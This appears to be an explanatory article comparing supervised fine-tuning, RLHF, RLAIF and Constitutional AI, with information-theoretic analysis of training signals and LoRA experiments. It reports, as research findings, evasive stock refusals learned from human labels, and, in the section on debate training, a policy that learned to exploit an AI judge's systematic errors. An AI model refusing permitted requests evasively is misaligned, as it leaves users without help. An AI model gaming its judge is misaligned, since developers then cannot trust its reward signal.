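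In practice, the detour through a reward model helps. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts, starting from SFT on about 117,000 examples. They then used about 93,000 human comparisons in two ways. Offline DPO trained the policy on the comparisons. For online DPO, they fitted a reward model of the same size to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and used the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair. The loss and settings were the same in both cases. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference reports these win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the evaluator:

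| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO starting from SFT took as many training steps as a single pass of offline DPO, so extra training can't explain its lead. The number of samples didn't seem to matter either, since nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely changed the result. The lead stayed at 10 to 12 points when the team trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons.

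The reward in these runs came from human preferences. In one variation, an AI judge, GPT-4o, chose between pairs of summaries that the SFT model had written. Online DPO starting from SFT only matched offline DPO in this variation, as one would expect when both train on the SFT model's own summaries. But a round of online DPO after offline DPO still improved the policy, without any new labels from GPT-4o.

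Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation–verification gap, meaning that a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. They illustrate it with a maze. Learning to recognise a good route takes only examples showing that routes which reach the goal without crossing a wall beat all others, whereas learning to walk the maze requires knowing the right direction at every cell.

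Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones, even when they can represent both. The reward model therefore learns a fairly simple rule that fits the comparisons, and RL searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. This means RL in effect searches only policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, whereas offline DPO searches all the policies the network can represent, including many that fit the comparisons but follow no simple rule. The team proved that DPO would find the same policy as RL if it could search the same restricted set, but they know of no practical way to impose the restriction without training the reward model first. On this account, RL's advantage comes from assuming that a simple rule lies behind the preferences, not from any new information, and it disappears once there is enough data to determine the policy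 directly.

If the account is right, a reward model should work even when it is smaller than the policy. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of several sizes to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one of the same size, and one larger than the policy brought no visible gain.

Online training should also lose its lead on tasks where recognising a good answer is as hard as writing one. The team tested two such tasks. The first limited summaries to two words, with GPT-4o providing the preferences as AI feedback. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons and online DPO won 23.2%. The second replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden reference summary. A reward model that predicted this score perfectly would have to contain the reference, so writing the best summary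 would only require copying it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO scored 0.352.

Both results fit the hypothesis but have other possible explanations. Twenty-five attempts at a two-word summary include few distinct candidates, so the reward model has less to choose from. A reward model that can't predict the hidden reference may just rank summaries badly. The experiments cover one task and models of at most 6.9 billion parameters. They compare two uses of preference data rather than RLAIF with strong demonstrations.

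They are also compatible with Sharma and colleagues' doubt about judges. A language model may be better at writing an answer than at comparing two, even if a reward model trained on reliable comparisons is easier to learn than a policy. Whether training with an AI judge benefits from that difference in difficulty depends on how reliable the judge's verdicts are. When a judge scores new answers throughout training, as in direct-RLAIF, the data processing argument doesn't apply in the same form, because each verdict is new data.

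### Changing the model less

Fine-tuning on a new task can erode a model's other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL caused much less forgetting than SFT at the same performance on the new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The RL runs always used a verifiable success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty.

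For SFT in mathematics, DeepSeek R1 wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, and the team kept one with the correct final answer. GPT-4o supplied the chemistry answers in the same way. The team then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, following instructions and programming. More aggressive training usually improves the new skill more but also does more damage to old ones, so the team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As the new skill improved, scores on the six benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops. Repeating the chemistry SFT runs with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters didn't improve the trade-off.

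The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the original model. The measure is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = E[ log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x) ]

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and the average is over prompts x from the new task and answers y that the original model would write. (The usual KL penalty in RL averages over the trained model's answers instead.) Developers can calculate this without testing any of the old abilities.

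To examine the relationship in detail, the team built a small task from images of handwritten digits. The network had to name a digit of the right parity, so for a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy at recognising pictures of clothing. A curve based on the KL measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL runs, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the network's weights had changed. For the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

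The digit task also shows the cause. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the original network gives 12% to each even digit and 8% to each odd one (invented figures). RL can reach perfect accuracy by raising all five even digits to 20%. SFT with the label "0" for every even digit has to raise 0 to 100%. Both policies are always correct, but the KL divergence from the original, averaged over each new policy's own answers, is 0.51 for RL and 2.12 for SFT.

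Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, with a success-or-failure reward and under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training finds the policy closest to the original among those that always succeed. This happens because training samples answers from the current policy and shifts probability towards the ones that succeed, so successful answers that were already common stay common. The proof doesn't strictly cover neural networks, which lack some of the mathematical structure it needs.

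Further runs separated the effect of training on the model's own samples from the effect of penalising wrong answers. On the chemistry task, a method that sampled from the model and only reinforced correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, which also penalises wrong ones. A method that used both correct and incorrect answers from other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT. These results contradict Lai and colleagues, who had attributed RL's advantage to learning from wrong answers.

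But the same experiments also support using demonstrations. In the digit task, the team calculated the correct labels that would change the network least, and SFT on those labels forgot less than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. These results depended on the distribution the model learned, and imitation can preserve old abilities if the demonstrations are close enough to what the student would write. DeepSeek R1's long solutions are probably far from what a 3B model would write, so the mathematics comparison may exaggerate SFT's general disadvantage.

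The preference for nearby answers should partly carry over to AI judges, since RLAIF also samples from the policy. The theorem doesn't apply, because a judge gives graded scores. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises a graded score puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however unusual that answer was for the original model. RLAIF normally includes the penalty, but a judge that gives high scores to an odd style could still move the policy far from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether their result holds at the scale of frontier models, and why a large KL shift on one task should damage performance on others.

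### RLAIF against an SFT baseline

The direct evidence for AI feedback begins with a 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues. According to Lambert, developers have since extended AI feedback from replacing human preference labels to scoring answers against rubrics. Lee and colleagues used a small PaLM 2 model, XS, as the policy and the much larger PaLM 2 L as the main judge. The table shows how often human raters preferred each policy's output to the SFT baseline's.

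| Training | Judge | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF | PaLM 2 L | 71% | 63% |
| RLAIF | PaLM 2 XS | 68% | Not tested |
| Direct-RLAIF | PaLM 2 XS | 74% | 66% |

On pairs of summaries where people had a clear preference, the small judge agreed with them 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large one. Yet the policy trained with the small judge did almost as well against SFT as the one trained with the large judge, and the 3-point difference was not statistically significant. Direct-RLAIF, which uses no reward model, did better still with the same small judge.

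For summaries, the SFT baseline's teacher was much weaker than the judge. The baseline learned from summaries that Reddit users had attached to their own posts, and raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the Reddit users' own 79% of the time. Sharma and colleagues would expect such a gain from a judge more capable than the teacher. For dialogue, the baseline was an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS with no task-specific demonstrations. Lee and colleagues published no comparison with a PaLM 2 XS model trained to copy PaLM 2 L's answers, which would test the demonstration view.

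Using the small judge for summaries doesn't fully remove this problem. The judge was an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 XS, while the policy was a version trained on Reddit summaries, so the judge might still have been the better summariser. The dialogue result for direct-RLAIF is harder to explain this way, because the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint. After training with its own scores as the reward, the model beat that checkpoint 66% of the time. By contrast, a model that copies its own unselected answers has nothing to learn on average, for the same reason that a uniform penalty cancels out, and Geng and colleagues found that it can even get slightly worse.

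Some of that gain could reflect length, since the RL policies tended to write longer answers than the SFT models. After a correction for length, RLAIF and RLHF still beat SFT in the main experiments, but neither brought a meaningful improvement on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences. The model might also have gained as much from SFT on its own best answers, selected using scores from the judge, which would still require the judge but perhaps not RL.

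## The view that the two stages do different jobs

The judges in Lee and colleagues' experiments scored policies that could already summarise a post or hold a conversation. A model fresh from pretraining may be unable to do either. It only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, and a judge's preference between two such continuations teaches it little about answering. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, therefore calls SFT a "critical first step" that gets the model to answer passably.

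On this third view, demonstrations teach the model to give roughly the right kind of answer, and feedback then selects among the answers it can give. Each signal makes up for a weakness in the other, since SFT can't penalise the model's own bad answers and RL can't reward good answers the model never samples.

Suppose a model responds to dangerous requests with a calm, reasoned refusal once in a thousand tries (the figures are invented). Then only about one in 500 pairs of sampled responses lets the judge choose a reasoned refusal over something else. If SFT first raises the rate to 30%, then 42% of pairs do.

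### How Constitutional AI built its demonstrations

The original example is *Constitutional AI*. Its largest models had 52 billion parameters and are now of historical interest, but the paper described both stages in detail and gave a reason for their order. Anthropic's previous assistant, trained on human feedback, often answered sensitive questions with stock replies such as "I can't answer that", because the crowdworkers who compared its answers had rewarded evasive ones. The team wanted to train a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without using human labels for harmlessness. It still used human comparisons as the training signal for helpfulness.

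The supervised stage starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful. The researchers give it a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app. They then instruct it to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.

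The two instructions together make up one principle. The team wrote 16 principles, many quite similar, and drew one at random for each round of critique and revision. Four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts produced about 730,000 revisions. A language model wrote about three quarters of the prompts, and crowdworkers wrote the rest.

The team then went back to a pretrained model and fine-tuned it on the revisions from all four rounds. To preserve helpfulness, it added about 270,000 of the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. Each revision appeared directly after the original prompt, without the first answer or the critique, so the student learned to give immediately the kind of answer its teacher had reached only after explicit instructions. A model can supply useful demonstrations without a stronger teacher because its answers improve when it receives a principle and a chance to revise.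 SFT then makes the improved answers its default.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller changes. A preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained on human labels scored each successive revision higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well in the largest models, but small models did better when they wrote a critique first.

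### Why the demonstrations came first

According to the paper, the supervised stage is mainly meant to change the distribution of the model's responses, so that RL needs less exploration (finding good answers by sampling) and less training overall. The same concern influenced the choice of principles. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores of the revisions, but the team expected it to make the revisions more varied, which would give RL a wider range of answers to choose from. The team did not measure this effect.

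The supervised model also wrote the answers that the judge compared. The team suspected this would help because, at the start of RL, the policy's answers would resemble those the preference model was trained on. The benefit fades as the policy changes and its answers move away from that training data, a problem Lee and colleagues describe as reward models going stale.

For the RL stage, the supervised model generated two answers to each of the harmful prompts. The judge, usually a pretrained model with no further training, received the conversation, a principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The team again had 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison, which made the preference model noticeably more robust than using the same principle throughout. The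 team trained the preference model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so only the harmlessness part of the RL reward tests an AI judge.

### Keeping the judge's doubts

The labels were the probabilities that the judge gave to A and B. These soft labels worked much better than hard labels, which record only the winner. The team attributes this to the judge's probabilities being fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

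Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting difference in reward score between two answers is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the label for the preferred answer. The difference is 0.4 for a label of 60%, 1.4 for 80% and 4.6 for 99%. For a hard label of 100%, no finite difference is large enough, because the loss keeps falling as the two scores move apart. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the other by 1.5 for the 60% label and by 99 for the 99% label.

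The problem returned when the team had the judge reason step by step before choosing. The reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on them learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more. The tighter limit must have turned nearly all of them into 40% or 60%, which removed almost all information about how strongly the judge preferred the winner. The improvement therefore probably came from smaller differences in reward.

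### How the models compared

Crowdworkers conversed with two models at once and chose the better answer to each message. The team collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. It converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one side will win. The table lists the main models from most to least harmless.

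| Model | Starting point | Signal for helpfulness | Signal for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full constitutional model | Supervised-only model | Human comparisons | AI comparisons |
| Helpful and harmless RLHF | Pretrained model | Human comparisons | Human comparisons |
| Supervised-only model | Pretrained model | Answers from the helpful model | The helpful model's revisions |
| Helpful-only RLHF | Pretrained model | Human comparisons | None |

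The supervised-only model was more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model it came from, but less helpful than either RLHF model. Adding RL made it much more harmless without losing much helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, the resulting model was more harmless than the models trained on human feedback. The version whose judge reasoned before choosing was slightly more harmless still, but slightly less helpful.

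Sharma and colleagues' hypothesis, if it holds generally, predicts little benefit from a judge no more capable than the teacher. The gain over the supervised-only model counts against this, since the judge here was typically a pretrained model, while the teacher had also been trained with RLHF. But the hypothesis came from tests of instruction-following, not safety.

The lead over human feedback is harder to interpret. The team told its crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The RLHF model was trained on earlier human labels, from workers who had no such instruction and tended to favour evasive answers. The test therefore penalised the model for evasiveness it had learned from those labels. Its harmlessness score fell late in training, which the team attributes to growing evasiveness.

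A separate measure supports that reading. The team trained a model to predict people's ratings of how harmful a conversation is, from 0 to 4, and used it to score answers to 64 hand-picked prompts. By this measure, the helpful and harmless RLHF model became steadily less harmful during training, as the constitutional models did. The team warns that these absolute ratings may be poorly calibrated, because workers differ in how they use the scale. The Elo result shows that AI labels can produce a harmless model that explains its refusals, but it doesn't establish that AI labels are better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

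### When RL ran too long

Too much RL made the constitutional models worse. Some became overly harsh with users who sent harmful prompts. Others added stock reassurance, like "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to such prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly rejected the idea, then told the user they were valued exactly as they were and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more.

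The supervised model had probably written such sentences occasionally, which would have been harmless. But if the preference model scored them even slightly higher regardless of the question, RL would keep making them more common. A selection stage therefore needs a stopping point as well as a good starting point. The team rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or overwrought answers. This seemed to help, but the team judged the improvement by reading samples and gave no measurements.

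### No run without the supervised stage

The experiments show that RL added something to the supervised stage, because they compare the supervised stage alone with the supervised stage followed by RL. They did not test whether demonstrations reduced the exploration and training that RL needed, which was a reason for the design, because no run applied AI feedback directly to the pretrained model.

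The RLHF runs offer some indirect evidence to the contrary. They started from pretrained models without any demonstrations, and the helpful and harmless version still outperformed the supervised-only model on both measures. In its previous work, the team had begun RLHF after context distillation, a form of imitation in which a model learns to behave without a prompt as it would with one. The team dropped this step because it helped little compared with RL.

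But those runs don't show that AI feedback could have worked without demonstrations. The models learned to refuse evasively, and a short stock refusal is probably much easier to find by sampling than a thoughtful explanation. Defenders of the two-stage sequence could say that RL reinforced evasive refusals because reasoned ones were rare in the samples. However, the human labels also rewarded evasion, so the models would likely have learned it even if reasoned refusals had been common.

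The runs were only partly matched on compute. All the RL runs used the same prompts and training settings, so they are comparable from the start of RL onwards. But by then the constitutional runs had already received an extra round of fine-tuning, on data that took nearly 1.5 million generated critiques and revisions to produce. If the supervised stage shortened RL, a fair estimate of the compute saved would have to subtract the compute used to generate that data and fine-tune on it.

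The supervised-only model was at a larger disadvantage against the full one. It made a single pass over its data, whereas the RL stage drew on about 1.28 million prompts, four times as many as the supervised stage. RL also used the human comparisons for helpfulness directly, while the supervised-only model learned from them only indirectly, through the helpful model's answers. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the longer training and the additional human data. A stricter test would have used the same computation for further SFT, for example on the supervised model's own answers that the judge ranked highest.

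Patel calls this kind of SFT "rejection sampling". It complicates the third view because it uses the SFT loss to do the job the view assigns to RL. The supervised stage of *Constitutional AI* likewise relied on a model's criticism of its own answers. The two jobs are easier to tell apart by their data than by their algorithms. One introduces answers the model would rarely give on its own, and the other ranks the answers it currently gives.

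### What Anthropic does now

Anthropic still uses a constitution for both jobs, though it says its approach has "evolved significantly". It has replaced the short principles of 2022 with a document of more than 20,000 words that explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, Claude. The company says Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including suitable responses and rankings of possible responses.

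Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, described the process in a *Scaling Laws* interview (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). To produce supervised data, a model receives the full constitution and reasons about what it would recommend in a given conversation. During RL, a model compares responses and reasons about which fits the constitution better, and its judgment provides the reward. Anthropic has also added training on documents about the constitution, which *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) lists with SFT and RL as contributing to Claude's alignment.

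## How much information each signal carries

Anthropic's constitution can guide both the writing of a response and the ranking of two responses, but a written response specifies each of perhaps 500 tokens, while a ranking specifies only which response was better. Researchers have quantified this difference using information theory and used the results to argue about how much RL can teach a model and how many of its parameters have to change.

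The unit is the bit. Learning that something with probability p has happened gives −log₂ p bits of surprise, which is 1 bit for heads on a fair coin, 3 bits for a one-in-eight event and nothing for a certainty. The average surprise over all possible outcomes is the entropy. Leslie (2012), in *Capacity of the Binary Symmetric Channel*, describes it as the average number of bits gained by learning the outcome. For a result that can only be pass or fail, with probability p of a pass, it is

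H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.72 at 0.2, 0.47 at 0.1 and 0.08 at 0.01. The table applies the two formulas to typical training signals.

| Signal | Most it can carry | What the bits describe |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of 500 tokens, at 1 bit per token | 500 bits | The teacher's exact text |
| Pass-or-fail reward, model succeeds half the time | 1 bit | Whether the answer passed |
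| Pass-or-fail reward, model succeeds 1% of the time | 0.08 bits | Whether the answer passed |
| Comparison by a perfect judge | 1 bit | Which answer is better |
| Comparison by a judge that errs at random 20% of the time | 0.28 bits | Which answer is better |
| Average of eight votes by a judge | 3.2 bits | The judge's opinion, mistakes included |

All these figures are upper bounds. They measure how much a perfect learner could gain from the signal, and a model may learn far less in a real training run.

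### The bits in a demonstration

The SFT loss already measures surprise, but uses natural logarithms. Dividing it by 0.69 converts it to bits, so a token the model gave a probability of 0.5 carries 1 bit, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 carries 6.6 bits. A whole demonstration carries −log₂ π_θ(y | x) bits, the sum over its tokens.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that language models usually have a loss of around 1 bit per token, and the 500 bits in the table are based on that figure. Adding up the loss over a model's first pass through a dataset gives an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise the dataset. The paper notes that this overestimates what the model needs for learning that carries over to new cases.

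This is because much of the surprise has nothing to do with the task. In the apples problem, the model gave "4" a probability of 50%, so the right number carried 1 bit. If it gave the comma after "apples" a probability of 20% (an invented figure), the comma carried 2.3 bits. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) tries to separate the two kinds of surprise. It uses a frozen copy of the model to estimate how much task-specific information each token contains, then weights the SFT loss accordingly.

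*sft v rl* (2025), a blog post with short proofs, gives a narrower count. If a share α of the model's own attempts at a problem would succeed, then under simple symmetry assumptions, a successful demonstration of any length carries log₂(1/α) bits about which answers are good. That is about 10 bits if one attempt in a thousand would succeed, and about 20 bits if one in a million would.

The two counts are consistent, because the probability of writing a particular successful answer is the probability of succeeding at all times the probability of that answer among the successes. Taking logarithms gives

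−log₂ π_θ(y | x) = log₂(1/α) − log₂ π_θ(y | x, success)

If α is one in a thousand, about 10 bits of a 500-bit demonstration distinguish success from failure, and the other 490 distinguish the teacher's answer from other successful answers. Those 490 bits may include a better method or a clearer style, but they may also be accidents of wording.

### The bits in a verdict

A pass-or-fail result carries at most 1 bit, even though RL can change billions of parameters after a single one. Thinking Machines Lab explains this with the policy-gradient update, which multiplies the direction ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) by the advantage A. The direction is a very long list of numbers, but it depends only on the model and the answer it has just written, so all the information the update contains about the reward comes through A. By the data processing inequality, the update can't contain more information about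 the reward than A does. If A can take B different values, that is at most log₂ B bits, whatever the size of the model.

This holds for policy-gradient methods that give each answer a single score. A model could learn much more from each attempt if RL also trained it to predict how its environment responds. The ceiling is zero if the model never succeeds, because every result is then the same.

If the model succeeds once in a thousand tries, one pass-or-fail result carries about 0.011 bits on average, while a teacher's successful answer carries about 10. But as *sft v rl* points out, the demonstration loses this advantage if the developer has to find it by sampling from the model and discarding failures. That takes about a thousand attempts, whose results together carry about 11 bits, so rejection sampling gets its information about success from the same pass-or-fail results as RL.

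When a model makes several attempts at the same problem, the reward usually carries less than 1 bit per attempt. If the problem has a single right answer, checking the attempts either shows which of their final answers is right or shows that none is. With M different final answers, there are M + 1 possible results, so the reward carries at most log₂(M + 1) bits. For a group of 32 attempts, that is at most about 5 bits, and less if several of them reach the same answer. This limit assumes a verifiable reward and may not hold for an AI judge, which could approve several different answers.

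In the simplest case, an AI judge compares two answers that are equally likely to be the better one, and a perfect judge's choice carries 1 bit. A judge that is wrong at random 20% of the time behaves like a binary symmetric channel, which flips each transmitted bit with a fixed probability. Leslie gives the capacity of such a channel as 1 minus the entropy of the error, which here is 1 − H(0.2) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits per comparison. The judge would need about 1,800 comparisons to supply as many bits as the 500-token demonstration.

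The formula also applies to the two PaLM 2 judges that Lee and colleagues used for summaries. The large judge agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs and the small one on 62.7%. If their errors were random and each judge only named a winner, a comparison by the large judge would carry about 0.24 bits about human preferences, and one by the small judge about 0.05. Yet the policies trained with the two judges did almost equally well against the SFT baseline, perhaps because the judges labelled enough pairs for random errors to average out. The judges also gave graded preferences, which may have carried more information than a simple choice would.

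A judge with a consistent bias can still provide the maximum of one bit of information per verdict. If it always chose the longer answer, that bit would be about its preference for length and might contain no information about quality.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a finer signal. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They sampled the judge eight times for each solution and used the share of favourable votes as the reward. This reward has nine possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and it reaches that maximum only if all nine are equally common. In an invented example where 45% of solutions got no favourable votes, 45% got all eight and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven scores, the average would be about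 1.65 bits.

Even then, at most 1 of those bits can be about correctness, because a solution is either correct or not. Suppose half the solutions are correct and each vote is wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, eight votes carry about 0.89 bits about correctness. If all eight votes always make the same errors, they carry 0.28 bits, the same as one vote. Kenton and colleagues found that in the runs where the policy faced the judge alone, the policy learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors. The judge's verdicts became a poorer guide to correctness during training, although the possible scores, and so the 3.2-bit ceiling, stayed the same.

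Splitting the judgment into parts can increase the maximum information it carries. A rubric with ten yes-or-no criteria yields up to 10 bits if training uses each verdict separately, but only 3.5 bits if it adds them up, since the total has eleven possible values. Susan Zhang, a researcher whom *sft v rl* cites, points out that the limit of one bit per attempt comes from scoring only whole answers. A separate pass-or-fail score for every token could carry as many bits as the answer has tokens, provided the scores don't simply repeat one another.

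### When the model is usually right

A pass-or-fail reward carries the most information when the model succeeds half the time, so RL might seem to overtake SFT as a model improves. This impression comes from comparing −log₂ p, the surprise of seeing a right answer to which the model gave probability p, with H(p), the average surprise of learning whether the model's answer was right. At p = 0.001, the right answer carries 10 bits and the pass-or-fail result 0.01. At p = 0.5, both carry 1 bit. At p = 0.9, the right answer carries 0.15 bits and the result 0.47, about three times as much.

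But the comparison isn't fair, because the first curve shows the surprise of one particular outcome, while the second shows an average over outcomes. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 90%, that answer is wrong about one time in ten. The first curve leaves out those cases, in which the right answer is a large surprise.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If these probabilities are well calibrated, seeing the right answer carries on average

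0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits

If the model outputs the first answer and the feedback shows only whether it is right, the feedback carries H(0.5), or 1 bit. If the model samples its answer from its own probabilities, as in RL, the feedback carries 0.91 bits on average.

The order can't reverse. Anyone who sees the right answer can check the guess against it, so the right answer includes everything in the pass-or-fail result. It also contains something extra whenever the guess is wrong and more than one alternative remains:

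bits in the right answer = H(p) + (1 − p) × (bits needed to pick out the right answer among the others)

In the example, the extra part is 0.5 × 0.97, which accounts for the difference between 1.49 and 1. With only two possible answers, the extra part is zero and the signals are equally informative, because learning that one answer is wrong identifies the other.

The correction removes RL's apparent advantage above 50%, but it applies only when there is one right answer. An essay or a summary can be good in many ways. A teacher's good summary doesn't show whether the model's own, different summary was also good, but a judge's verdict might. So for tasks like these, where developers mostly use AI judges, neither signal necessarily contains all the information in the other.

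The graph looks worse for RL if the success rate is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Going from one success in 100,000 attempts to certain success spans five factors of ten, and a pass-or-fail result carries more than half a bit only within the last of them. Plotting it this way assumes that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of training. Near the top, the error rate may be a better measure of progress. On a logarithmic scale of error rate, the step from 90% to 99% success is as large as the step from 0% to 90%.

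### Do the bits explain why small updates are enough?

If RL supplies few bits, a model may not need many parameters to store what it learns. The experiments in *LoRA Without Regret* made this argument well known. LoRA, which Sharma and colleagues used in their PPO runs, replaces each of the model's weight matrices, W, with W′:

W′ = W + γBA

Training changes the small matrices B and A, which together form an adapter, and γ is a constant. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. At rank 1, the adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in the model.

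Thinking Machines Lab trained the base version of that model with RL on mathematics problems, with a verifiable reward for correct answers. It chose Llama because the Qwen models' pretraining data included material that improves mathematical performance, which makes it harder to tell what RL has taught. With the learning rate tuned separately for each setting, the rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training every parameter.

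The estimate behind this result uses one dataset, on which the team took about 10,000 problems and sampled 32 answers to each. At 1 bit per answer, the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li had found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so 3 million parameters should hold about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times as much as needed. If the 32 answers to each problem carry no more than 5 bits together, the maximum falls to about 50,000 bits.

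In SFT, by contrast, low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning at first but later fell behind on two large demonstration datasets, one for instruction following and one for reasoning. When they fell behind depended on their rank, as would be expected if they had run out of capacity.

These results confirm that a change small enough to fit in a rank-1 adapter can produce the full benefit of RL on these mathematics tasks. They don't show that the model absorbed 320,000 bits, or that a small adapter sufficed because the number of bits was small.

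An experiment with far smaller adapters suggests that the useful change can be much smaller than the ceiling. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on GSM8K, about 7,500 school mathematics problems, rewarding exact matches. They made all of the model's layers share the same few trainable numbers, which reduced the update to 13 parameters (26 bytes, or 208 bits). Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with RL, while SFT with 13 parameters reached 83%. The RL training used four samples per problem and three passes over the data, so the rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times as much as the parameters could store.

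The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates what the model learned. In the team's table of results on harder problems, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, so part of the gain probably came from adapting to the prompt or the answer format. The other tests in that table are more convincing. The model averaged 40.3% across six benchmarks before training, 50.1% after RL with 13 parameters and 55.2% after full RL. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Llama models improved much less with such tiny updates, so the result depends heavily on the starting model.

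If the model needs only a small adjustment, a small adapter should be enough even when the training signal is rich. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports training a rank-32 adapter on only 100 problems to imitate the token probabilities of models that had already gone through RL. A teacher's probabilities for every token contain far more information than pass-or-fail results, but the adapter changed less than 0.5% of the parameters and still matched the RL-trained models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, for all four pairs of models tested.

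In the 2026 Stanford course report *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis tested the link between bits and rank directly. If the bit count explains the match, richer rewards should require higher ranks. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with the same RL algorithm and three kinds of reward: a program's check of the final answer, a reward model's score for each reasoning step, and a stronger model's signal for each token. For each reward, Gernitis did three runs at each of five adapter ranks and three with full training.

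| Reward | Rank 1 | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer checked by a program | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Score for each reasoning step (best point in training) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Teacher's signal for each token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

Rank 1 matched full training every time, and higher ranks brought no consistent gain. Gernitis concludes that the bit count doesn't determine how large an adapter has to be, which goes somewhat too far for runs this small. Each run had 100 steps, with 16 answers per step and at most 1,536 tokens per answer. At 1 bit per token, even the richest signal carried at most about 2.5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter for a model of this size has roughly a million parameters and could hold most of that. With only 100 test problems, differences of 5 points could also be chance. The experiment does show that a rank-1 match alone isn't evidence that a signal carries one bit per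 answer, because rank 1 also matched full training with signals that carry many more.

Capacity also doesn't explain why a larger adapter sometimes does worse. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that high-rank adapters could abruptly collapse during RL with verifiable rewards. Whether LoRA matched full training depended on the training set-up, including the batch size and learning-rate schedule. The figure of 2 bits per parameter came from training whole networks, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) notes that nobody had measured whether adapters store as much. That paper measured 3.95 bits per parameter for full fine-tuning, so the estimate is uncertain by about a factor of two even without adapters.

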